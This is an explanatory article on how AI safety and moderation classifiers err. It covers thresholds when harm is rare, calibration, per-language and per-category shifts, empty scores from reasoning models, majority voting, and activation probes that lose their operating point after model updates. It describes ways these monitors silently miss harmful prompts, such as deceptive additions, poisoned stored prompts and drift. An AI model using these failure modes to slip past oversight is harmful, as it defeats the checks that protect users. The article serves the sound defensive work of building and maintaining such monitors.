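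In general, if a fraction π of messages is harmful, the share of flags that are right is

π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f).

On a benchmark where half of the items are harmful, the same classifier would be right on 98.9% of its flags, even though its miss rate and false-alarm rate are unchanged.

This comparison of the rules assumes that z, the sum behind the score, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −2.33 for harmless messages and 1.28 for harmful ones. A score threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0, then flags 90% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones, as in the example. The table shows how much the same classifier's results change under the other rules.

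| Rule | Harmful messages caught, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 999,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold of 0.5 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Equal weight to m and f | 964 | about 35,600 | 2.6% |
| At most 0.1% false alarms | 698 | 999 | 41% |
| At least 99% detection | 990 | 99,900 | 1.0% |
| A miss costs 100 false alarms | 878 | about 7,300 | 11% |

When harm is rare, giving "equal weight" to both rates means treating a miss as much worse than a false alarm. One percentage point of the miss rate is ten messages here, while one percentage point of the false-alarm rate is 9,990, so an operator who weights the two points equally treats one miss as 999 times as bad as one false alarm.

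Rare harm also changes what a calibrated score means. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a balanced set, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is harmful. In the service above, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. If harmful and harmless messages each look like those in the balanced set, a score of 0.9 now means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. For an operator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold rises from 0.09 on the balanced set to 0.99 in the service.

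### The same threshold on other messages

A threshold can also fail because the scores shift. With the same two bell curves, suppose the operator sets the threshold in one language, and every equivalent message in another language gets a z that is 1 lower, or 1 higher.

| Messages | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| z is 1 lower | 61% | 0.04% |
| Original language | 90% | 1% |
| z is 1 higher | 99% | 9.2% |

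The classifier ranks messages equally well in all three cases, with a ROC-AUC of 0.995. But speakers of one language get less protection, while speakers of another have nine times as many messages wrongly blocked, and these errors recur with every similar message.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes this pattern in a multilingual toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5. It compared hateful texts that avoid explicit language with similar but harmless texts in eleven languages. The classifier flagged 39–62% of the harmless texts, depending on the language, and missed 19–54% of the hateful ones. According to the paper, the classifier's calibration in each language determines which error that language's speakers mostly encounter. Setting a separate threshold for each language would even out the errors but not remove them, because the ROC-AUC was only 0.52–0.64,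 close to guessing.

Sometimes the training data causes the repeated errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an early design of the guard model's training data included translations of harmful texts but not of harmless ones. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It gave the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" a score close to 1, so no sensible threshold would have let the sentence pass. The developers then changed the design to balance harmful and harmless examples within every language.

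If a score still separates harmful from harmless texts in a new language and its values have only shifted, a new threshold may be enough. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests this for languages with little training data. It keeps a score learned from better-resourced languages, picks the threshold with the best F1 on a few harmful and a few harmless examples in the new language, and then keeps that threshold fixed. With so few examples, the estimated detection rate is rough. If an operator measures 90% detection on 20 harmful texts, the true rate could easily be ten points lower.

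The same problem occurs across harm categories within one language. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well its moderation model separates each of 13 categories from other text. The scores, measured as the area under the precision–recall curve (roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over all detection rates), range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A threshold that works well for sexual content may therefore produce many more errors on threatening harassment.

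With several categories, false alarms also add up. If a service blocks a message when any of 13 categories exceeds its threshold, and each category does so for 0.1% of harmless messages, the service can block up to 1.3% of harmless messages. Mistral, a French AI company, lets customers set a threshold for each category. Microsoft advises customers who have confirmed an error by its content filter to try different levels for each category.

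A fixed threshold can also produce different error rates on long and short texts. Suppose a classifier splits a document into passages and uses the highest score, and each harmless passage has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the passages were independent, a harmless document of 100 passages would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged. Averaging over the whole text can instead miss a short harmful part in a long document, because that part counts for less as the document grows. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies classifiers that read the activations of Google's Gemini models and reports that one new design handled long texts better than averaging did. Because the design improves only the score, an operator would still have to check the threshold separately on long and short texts.

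### After a model update

A model update can shift every score at once. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide says the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so custom policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* guide contains nearly the same warning. Mistral sets its default thresholds to perform best on an internal test set, which may be quite different from a customer's messages.

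The Perspective API is a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, its toxicity scores generally fell over time, and most of its other scores changed even more. A customer who kept a fixed toxicity threshold would have flagged fewer comments, even if people wrote the same things. The service closes at the end of 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its customers will then need another classifier and new thresholds, because the old ones have no meaning on a different classifier's scores.

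Some providers let customers delay a change. Oracle lets them choose between a fixed version and the current default, according to *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI*. Google Cloud's filter, Model Armor, has numbered versions and aliases such as "Stable", which point to whichever version Google currently recommends. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Stable moved to version 3 in most regions on 18 September 2026. Customers there who used the alias got the new filter without changing anything.

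Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* explains that an old Model Armor filter version remains available for 90 days after a new one becomes Stable. After versions 1 and 2 retire on 17 December 2026, Model Armor will use the Stable version for requests that still name them. The filters within a version can also change. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* dates version 3 to 25 May 2026 and lists an upgrade to its filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content on 20 July.

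Google suggests testing a new version before adopting it in production. To reset a threshold, the operator needs labelled messages, and finding harmful ones takes a lot of work. If one message in a thousand is harmful, reviewers have to read about 100,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones. Reading only the flagged messages takes much less work, but it reveals only false alarms, not the harmful messages the classifier missed, so a threshold that is too high can stay in place for a long time.

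### Opposite errors in the same test

In September 2026, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured how differently models err when judging the same texts. The benchmark combined seven existing test sets, covering topics including harmful requests, prompts that only sound dangerous, immoral actions and insults against groups. Each set contributed about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. Six general language models, four guard models and three reference models judged the items. The general models had to choose between A (flag) and B (do not flag), and the software always took the more likely answer.

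| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. OLMo passed a slur-free statement that public schools should exclude disabled children.

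Both models' error rates barely changed between runs. Hu repeated 25 combinations of model and test set with three random seeds, and the standard deviation of the error rates was at most 0.012, with a median of zero. This is a weak test of stability, because the seed has little effect on a model that always picks the likelier answer. But it rules out chance as the explanation for the errors.

Some of the errors came from how Hu asked the question. When Hu swapped the letters so that B meant "flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on prompts that only sound dangerous fell from 97% to 33%. OLMo went from missing 80% of immoral actions to missing 2%, but also from flagging 3% of harmless actions to flagging 73%. Rewording the instructions usually had a smaller effect, and the direction of the errors stayed the same in 11 of 12 cases. An operator who keeps using one instruction therefore keeps a source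 of error in place along with the threshold.

The guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than the general models did, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items. ShieldGemma missed so many partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that these two models had their best F1 at a threshold near 0.1. A lower threshold might therefore catch some of the items they missed, though probably not those in categories they never learned.

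To compare models for a particular service, Hu computes an average cost, in which λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

R = (1 − π)f + πλm.

Among the compared models, OLMo makes the fewest errors when at most 5% of content is harmful, counting misses and false alarms equally. But if one message in a thousand is harmful, passing everything would produce even fewer errors, and OLMo is better than no classifier only if a miss is more than about 213 times as bad as a false alarm.

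### What temperature scaling changes

All six general models were also overconfident. Hu measured this with the expected calibration error. This sorts verdicts into groups by the model's stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is on average 95% confident in a group of verdicts and right on 75% of them, the gap is 20 points. The overall error ranged from 12.7 points for OLMo to 36.8 for Llama.

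The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides z by a constant T before computing the score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as sampling at a temperature T, but the developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples and uses the result as a probability. A T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5. Hu fitted one T per model on half the items and measured the calibration error on the other half. The best T values lay between 2.7 and 9.0, and the calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

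Dividing z by T = 9 changed none of the classifier's decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a message when z is positive, and dividing a positive number by 9 leaves it positive. For example, a harmless message with z = 4.4 scores 0.99 before the division and 0.62 after it. The lower score better reflects the uncertainty, but the classifier still flags the message. Llama's calibration error fell from 36.8 to 11.8 points, but the model still flagged 85% of the harmless items.

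Scaling also keeps the messages in the same order, so the ROC-AUC doesn't change, whatever the threshold. But the verdicts stay the same automatically only at a threshold of 0.5. If the operator had kept the threshold at 0.9, the message with z = 4.4 would have passed after scaling. To keep the old verdicts, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.56.

Temperature scaling can't remove a general tendency to flag, because it stretches or compresses z around zero without shifting it. Llama needs a shift, since its calibration error was only 3 points on harmful items but 73 points on harmless ones. Contextual calibration provides one by measuring a model's bias toward either label when the input has no content and correcting for it. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that contextual calibration usually worked better than temperature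 scaling for prompts, while temperature scaling helped more with responses. The study lacked separate validation data, so it fitted its temperatures on one small test set and applied them to all the others. An operator with few labels would have to do much the same.

Calibration is still useful because an operator needs calibrated scores to set the threshold by the cost rule. Moving the threshold, rather than calibration itself, changes the verdicts.

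### Moving the threshold or asking someone else

Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms but not misses, and it may add misses. Lowering it has the opposite effect. How favorable this tradeoff is depends on how well the scores separate harmful content from safe content, and for some models changing the threshold has little effect. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, the general-purpose model Gemma 3 27B gave nearly the same results across thresholds and tended to flag too much at all of them.

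Sending uncertain cases to people can reduce both kinds of error. The operator ranks messages by the model's confidence in its verdict, automates the verdicts with the highest confidence and has people judge the rest. The table gives Hu's error rates for the automated verdicts. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows how many of the model's errors remain when people review half the items.

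| Model | Error rate, all automated | Most confident 80% automated | Most confident 50% automated | Share of errors that remain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 36% |

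Reviewing a random half of the items would leave 50% of the errors, so choosing items by confidence helped for every model. It helped least for the two models with the most errors. More than a third of their errors were made with high confidence, so no reviewer would see them. Temperature scaling would not send these errors to a reviewer, because it doesn't change the ranking of items by confidence.

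A large service also cannot review half of all its messages. In the example with a million messages, even checking only the 10,890 flagged ones at one minute each would take about 180 hours. This review would catch the false alarms but none of the 100 misses.

A larger model can take over some of this work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a classifier that needs little compute handled the clear cases and passed the others to a language model. The combination used the language model less than 10% of the time and missed less than the language model did alone. This works where the two make different mistakes and the first classifier gives low-confidence scores to the cases it gets wrong.

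### When no score arrives

An even simpler repeated error occurs when the classifier returns nothing and the software around it fills in a number. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026) reports this failure in reasoning models, whose hidden reasoning counts towards the output length limit.

Leong asked three of them, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score 100 prompts from 0 to 1. Half were harmless, and half were harmful requests with text added to deceive a classifier. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score, because the reasoning used up all 16. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores and separated the two groups perfectly.

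Leong's software treated an empty answer as 1.0, the most unsafe score. As a result, 12 of 31 models appeared to rate everything as dangerous in an earlier trial with the 16-token limit, and Leong at first suspected their training. Software with the opposite default would have passed every harmful prompt. Both versions would give reproducible results without producing an error message.

For o3, Leong measured how the share of valid scores rises with the token limit n. The results follow an S-shaped curve,

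share of valid scores = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(n − n₅₀))),

where n₅₀ is the limit at which half of the answers contain a score and k sets how steep the curve is.

| Prompts | Half of the scores valid (95% interval) | 90% of the scores valid |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 46 tokens (41–51) | 59 tokens |
| Harmful, with the deceptive addition | 117 tokens (104–129) | 164 tokens |

An operator who tests the token limit only on ordinary messages could miss failures on harmful ones. At 80 tokens, the curve predicts a valid score for more than 99% of harmless prompts, but only 13% of harmful prompts received one. If the software treated empty answers as safe, the classifier would appear to work almost perfectly in that test but would let most attacks through.

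The exact figures apply only to o3, at its low reasoning setting and with one wording of the instruction. Leong added the measurements for harmful prompts after the original experiment, using about 20 at each limit. The harmful prompts were also longer and contained the deceptive addition, so the comparison can't show whether harmfulness itself made the model reason longer. Leong has no data on how often operators set limits as low as 16 tokens.

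A higher token limit doesn't always solve the problem. With a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still gave no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. It is safer to treat a missing score as a separate type of failure. OpenAI's moderation service can return an error in place of scores, and OpenAI advises developers to check for one before reading the scores. Mistral has a setting that blocks a request when the moderation call fails. Neither feature protects operators whose own code converts an empty reply into a number.

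### Why a majority vote keeps shared errors

An operator might hope to remove errors by running the classifier several times and taking the majority verdict. This works for random errors. Suppose the classifier flags a harmful message with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The majority of five runs is a flag with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Flag on a single run | Flag by majority of five |
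|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

Majority voting amplifies the classifier's existing tendency. If a single run is more than 50% likely to flag an input, voting makes a flag more certain, and if it is less than 50% likely, voting makes a pass more certain. With very many runs, the vote gives the same result as a single run at a temperature of 0.

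Suppose the classifier never flags 10 out of 100 harmful messages and flags each of the other 90 with probability 0.9. A single run misses 19 on average, the 10 it never flags and 9 of the others. A majority vote over five runs misses 10.8 on average, and more runs would bring this closer to 10 but never below it. More runs would not fix most of OLMo's misses in *Safety-Flag*, since the model gave the same answers whatever the seed. They would not fix the empty answers at 16 tokens either.

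Agreement between runs is also a poor guide to which verdicts are right. Hu drew five answers per item from each of six general models and used how often those answers agreed as a measure of confidence. For all six models, agreement identified errors less well than the probability the model assigned to its answer in a single run. With Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate on automated items, averaged over all possible shares of items automated, was 11.5% using agreement and 4.8% using the model's probability.

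Different models can correct one another, but only where their errors differ. If the scores of n models each vary around the right value with variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. With ρ = 0.5, even averaging a thousand models removes only about half of the variance. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that all the models make in the same direction.

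Majority voting among models would give the right result in one of Hu's examples and the wrong result in another. If Gemma, Mistral and OLMo voted on the statement about disabled children, Gemma and Mistral would outvote OLMo, and the system would correctly flag the statement. If Gemma, Mistral and Llama voted on the sentence about coming out, Mistral and Llama would outvote Gemma, the only model that was right, and the system would wrongly block the sentence every time.

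## What an embedding leaves out, and what happens when it changes

If a harmful message and a harmless one always get the same score, neither a new threshold nor a vote over repeated runs can separate them. Their scores match when their embeddings are identical or differ only in ways the classifier ignores. Updating the embedding model causes another problem, because the classifier then receives embeddings unlike those it learned from.

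### Two ways to read an embedding

A linear classifier computes a score z = w·h + b from the embedding h. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, w is (3, 4) and b is −2. A message with h = (0.6, 0.2) gets z = 1.8 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.6. A message with h = (1.0, −0.1) gets 3.0 − 0.4 − 2, which is also 0.6. The two embeddings differ by (0.4, −0.3), which is at right angles to w because 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0. A difference at right angles to w never changes the score, however large it is. In an embedding of 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 independent directions in which h can change without affecting the score.

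Classifiers ignore many directions in the embedding by design, since a message's topic or language should not decide whether it counts as harmful. But a classifier can miss a harmful text that differs from harmless ones mainly in a direction it ignores. It may ignore that direction because, for example, its training examples contained no harm of that kind.

The other common design is a similarity filter. It stores the embeddings of known harmful texts and flags any message whose embedding is close enough to one of them. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

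cos(h, e) = h·e / (|h| |e|),

where e is a stored example and the bars denote length. The value is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter flags everything within about 37° of a stored example. An operator can extend such a filter without any training, by adding another example.

The filter covers only the neighbourhoods of its examples, and each neighbourhood is a tiny share of all directions when embeddings are long. A 37° neighbourhood covers about a fifth of all directions when an embedding has two numbers, at most 0.5% when it has ten, and less than one part in 10²² when it has 100. Actual coverage is much better because real texts are not spread evenly over all directions, but a harmful request on a subject missing from the list will still usually lie outside every neighbourhood. A linear classifier flags everything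 on one side of a boundary, so it can catch harmful texts unlike any of its examples, though it may also misclassify them.

Cosine similarity can also be high for a reason unrelated to meaning. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, notes that a few coordinates with very large values dominate the raw cosines between language-model activations. For example, the embeddings (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because they share the 10, although the cosine similarity of their last two coordinates alone is 0. Subtracting each coordinate's average over many texts removes the shared part.

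### What never reaches the score

Either design may receive only part of the text, because models accept a limited number of tokens and the software usually cuts off the rest. If it keeps the first 256 tokens, two messages that differ only after that point have the same embedding and get the same verdict.

The network then has one vector per token and must reduce them to a single embedding, a step called pooling. With mean pooling, the embedding is the average of the token vectors, so z is the average of the tokens' individual values of w·h, plus b. Suppose b is 0, a harmful passage has 20 tokens worth +4 each, and every other token is worth −1. In a message of 40 tokens, z is 1.5 and the classifier flags it at a threshold of 0.5. In a message of 400 tokens, z is −0.75 and the same passage gets through. (In practice, the value of a token also depends on the text around it.)

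Last-token pooling uses only the final token's vector, which can contain information from the whole text but leaves out anything the network didn't carry forward to it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, on a task about who wrote a text. Linear classifiers trained on one version worked nearly as well on the other when applied to the tokens of the text itself. At the final position, even classifiers trained separately for each version recovered the information less well after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. The task had nothing to do with safety, but a safety classifier that uses only the last token could lose information in the same way.

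### Negation and alarming words

Texts with opposite meanings can have very similar embeddings. In one example, *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a close paraphrase and a negation with the original sentence, which is about a polar bear study that might help fight obesity. The paraphrase should be much more similar to the original, but most of the general-purpose embedding models failed this test. A similarity filter built on such a model might flag a warning against a dangerous act because the warning resembles a stored request for help with that act.

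The embedding may still contain the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in models that embed images and text together, adding "not" moved a text's embedding by 31% of its length, in roughly similar directions for different concepts. If the embedding's length stays the same, the original and negated texts have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would treat them alike. A linear classifier could give weight to the direction of the move if the labels in its training examples depend on negation.

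Linear classifiers have trouble with harmless texts that sound dangerous. Tsatsos trained them on the activations of four language models processing XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. On types of prompt held out from training, the classifiers reached a ROC-AUC of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the characters of the text.

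On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the advantage was smaller, at 0.67–0.84 against 0.64. At their default threshold, the classifiers flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the classifiers partly detect the appearance of harm. These errors may come from w as much as from the embedding, since there were only 450 training prompts.

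### A reported collapse

A linear classifier also depends on each number in the embedding keeping its meaning. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when embeddings change and nobody retrains the classifier. They took 10,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, a public collection from news sites. Human raters had judged half of them toxic. Two Qwen models converted each comment into a last-token embedding of 896 or 1,024 numbers, which the researchers scaled to length 1. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 7,000 of the comments and froze it.

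Sahoo and colleagues simulated an update to the language models by altering the embeddings of the 2,000 test comments in one of three ways. They added random noise to every number, added the same fixed vector to every embedding, or rotated all the embeddings. They then scaled each embedding back to length 1. A parameter σ set the amount of drift, and they raised it in steps up to 0.15.

With drift up to σ = 0.01, the ROC-AUC fell by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028, it had dropped from 0.85–0.90 to 0.4975, which is chance level. It stayed near chance as the drift increased, and was roughly 0.46–0.52 for all three methods at the largest drift. Yet the classifier's mean confidence, the probability it assigned to its own verdicts, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who tracked only average confidence could easily miss this failure.

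### Checking the arithmetic

Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1°, which is correct for the fixed vector, whose length is 0.02. For the random noise, σ is the standard deviation of each of the 896 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. Adding it to an embedding of length 1 turns the embedding by about 31°. The angles in the table follow from the paper's formulas.

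| Simulated drift | Turn at σ = 0.02 | Turn at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 31° | 77° |
| One fixed vector | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Rotation | 1.8° | 13.5° |

The random noise is therefore a much larger change than the paper's summary suggests, but by the paper's own estimate it should not reduce the classifier to chance. That estimate assumes a typical comment has a z of 1 or −1 and w has length √896, or about 30. The noise in z then has a standard deviation of 30 × 0.02 = 0.60, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 1² / 0.60² = 2.79. At this level, the noise flips a verdict only if it exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which is 1.67 standard deviations and happens about 5% of the time, although Sahoo and colleagues say classification fails below a ratio of about 3. If the scores form bell curves centred on 1 and −1, the ROC-AUC would fall from 0.88 to about 0.85.

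Standardisation could have amplified the noise. Before training, the researchers subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation across the training comments. In an embedding of length 1, a typical coordinate has a magnitude of about 0.033. If the coordinates vary independently by about that much between comments, noise of 0.02 becomes 0.6 standard deviations, which is the same ratio as before standardisation. If the embeddings have a large part in common, the coordinates vary much less, and dividing by their small standard deviations magnifies the noise.

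To bring the ROC-AUC down to 0.52 at σ = 0.028, the noise in z would have to be magnified to more than 30 times what the paper's formula gives. If small standard deviations alone caused this, they would have to be around 0.001. They would not have to be as small if the classifier put most of its weight on the least variable directions. Sahoo and colleagues report neither the standard deviations nor the length of w, so we can't tell from the paper whether the noise was magnified this way.

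Noise that strong would also push almost every z far from zero, raising mean confidence to about 0.98, but Sahoo and colleagues report a fall to 0.73. They write elsewhere that confidence in wrong verdicts approached 1.0, which fits amplified noise much better. The paper's error figures don't match either. At 51.7% accuracy, 48.3% of verdicts were wrong, and 72% of those is 34.8% of all comments, but the paper gives 38.4% as the share of confident errors. The numbers may come from different runs or different amounts of drift.

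The result for the fixed vector v is the hardest to explain. Before rescaling, the vector adds the same amount, σ(w·v), to every comment's z. Like the uniform shift between languages in the previous section, this can change verdicts but not the order of the scores. Standardisation amplifies the shift equally for all comments, and rescaling should matter little because the altered embeddings all have nearly the same length, so the ROC-AUC should barely change.

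Sahoo and colleagues caution that their simulated drift may not resemble a real model update, and their first open question is how large drift is in production. They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. However, their instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and their base model had 0.6 billion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of size.

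### Ranking after real updates

Real updates can rotate embeddings about as far as the simulated noise did without destroying the ranking. Tsatsos applied the four classifiers, unchanged, to two successors of each model: the developer's chat version and a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. In the DeepSeek versions, a prompt's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.79–0.96 with the original ones, a rotation of about 16° to 38°. Across all eight successors and both benchmarks, the ROC-AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. In all eight cases, new classifiers trained on the successors did slightly better than the originals had on the base models, which contradicts the idea that tuning generally makes harmful text harder to separate from harmless text.

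The effect of an update depends on which way it moves the embeddings. Random noise moves every text differently, which scrambles their order. A real update may move many texts together, or mostly at right angles to w, which disturbs the order less. Tsatsos also measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, which turned by 17° to 35°. If the classes are round clouds of equal size and only the angle θ matters, an old classifier keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° it keeps 87%, which lowers a ROC-AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the DeepSeek versions, the old classifiers kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the angles predict.

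Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning a model harmed classifiers more than quantisation did, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Duan froze linear classifiers trained on two models' activations and tested them in 2,520 combinations of task, update, layer and training sample. After quantisation, only 1.9% of the classifiers lost 0.05 or more in ROC-AUC, and none ended below 0.70. After fine-tuning with small sets of added weights, 43–54% lost that much, depending on the method, and about 14% ended below 0.70.

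The losses also depended on what the classifier was built to detect. Across all updates, 57% of the classifiers for personal data lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of those for harmful prompts and 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. When Duan retrained a sample of the damaged classifiers on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the loss. The embeddings therefore still contained the information, but the old w no longer matched it.

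Pooling may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Duan's main tests used only the last token, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight. But the models, tasks and kinds of training also differed, so this is a guess. In either case, the typical loss was far smaller than a fall from 0.85 to 0.50. In Duan's study, the median loss after fine-tuning was 0.04–0.06.

### Thresholds after real updates

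A classifier's verdicts can change even when its ranking of prompts stays stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model. In 18 comparisons with 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while the ROC-AUC never moved by more than 0.0058. The table shows a selection of the updates.

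| Update | False-alarm rate, multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts detected | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat version | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base versions | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat version | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
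| Tülu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

After the first Mistral update, the classifier flagged 15.1% of harmless prompts instead of 1.0%. After the second, it missed almost two thirds of harmful prompts instead of about a quarter. (The table's multiple for the first update is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) A test of ROC-AUC alone would have detected neither problem. Duan's criteria for an outdated classifier, which rely on ROC-AUC, flagged none of the 18.

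A uniform shift in scores, like the one a fixed vector causes, explains only part of this. Shire and Kim accounted for most of the changes by also allowing the spread of the harmless scores to change. Suppose these scores form a bell curve with 1% above the threshold. If they all rise by half a standard deviation, 3.4% lie above it. If the curve also becomes 20% wider, 6.4% do.

An update can disrupt the classifier even if only a small part of it points along w. Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned a Mistral model on safety data, and the average embedding of harmless prompts moved by 51, measured in standard deviations of the individual coordinates, at an angle of almost 88° to w. Nearly all of this movement had no effect on the classifier's score, but about 2 units lay along w, towards the harmful side. After the same amount of fine-tuning on general instructions, the average moved by 29 at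 almost exactly 90°, and the false-alarm rate changed much less. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the classifier treats as harmful, though they haven't shown that this is the cause.

These figures don't show how often a typical update causes such a failure. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first group of nine comparisons, which all started with a base model and in which the chat versions received prompts without their usual formatting. Further training of models that were already assistants had little effect. The classifiers also averaged over tokens. When Shire and Kim repeated the other nine comparisons using the last token position and a newly chosen layer, three gave a different result, and ROC-AUC fell by 0.048 in one of those.

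### One classifier for each model version

A guard model that processes the text with its own network keeps its embedding when the main model changes. An update can change the embedding of a classifier that uses the main model's activations or another company's embedding service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its findings informed the activation-based classifiers Google has deployed against misuse for cyberattacks. The operator of a classifier that depends on another model in this way has to treat the model version, w, b and the threshold as one unit, and retest it whenever the model's weights change.

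That test has to use the actual threshold. Rerunning stored harmless prompts through the new model gives the false-alarm rate, and rerunning stored harmful ones gives the miss rate. If only the false-alarm rate has changed, the operator can reset the threshold using the harmless prompts, without collecting new labels. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target, meaning at most 1.02% for a target of 1%. The detection rate did not always recover, and after the first Mistral update it settled at 35.1%, below the original 39.6%. The stored prompts also need protection, because an attacker who can replace 1% of them can make the reset classifier miss more than 98% of harmful prompts.

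If the ranking has also worsened, the operator can retrain the classifier or translate the new embeddings into the old coordinates. The translation needs only unlabelled texts that both models have embedded. In Duan's test, translation repaired all 111 outdated classifiers, where a repair meant recovering half of the lost ROC-AUC or getting back above 0.70. It is less reliable for thresholds. Shire and Kim found that, with one common method of fitting the translation, the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases.

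A similarity filter is easier to move to a new model. The operator has to re-embed the stored texts, because a cosine between an old and a new embedding can be meaningless, and then reset the similarity threshold. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, made a trained classifier easier to move too. They trained a linear classifier on each text's angles to several hundred fixed example texts. Because the examples are the same for every model, the classifier also works on models with embeddings of a different length.

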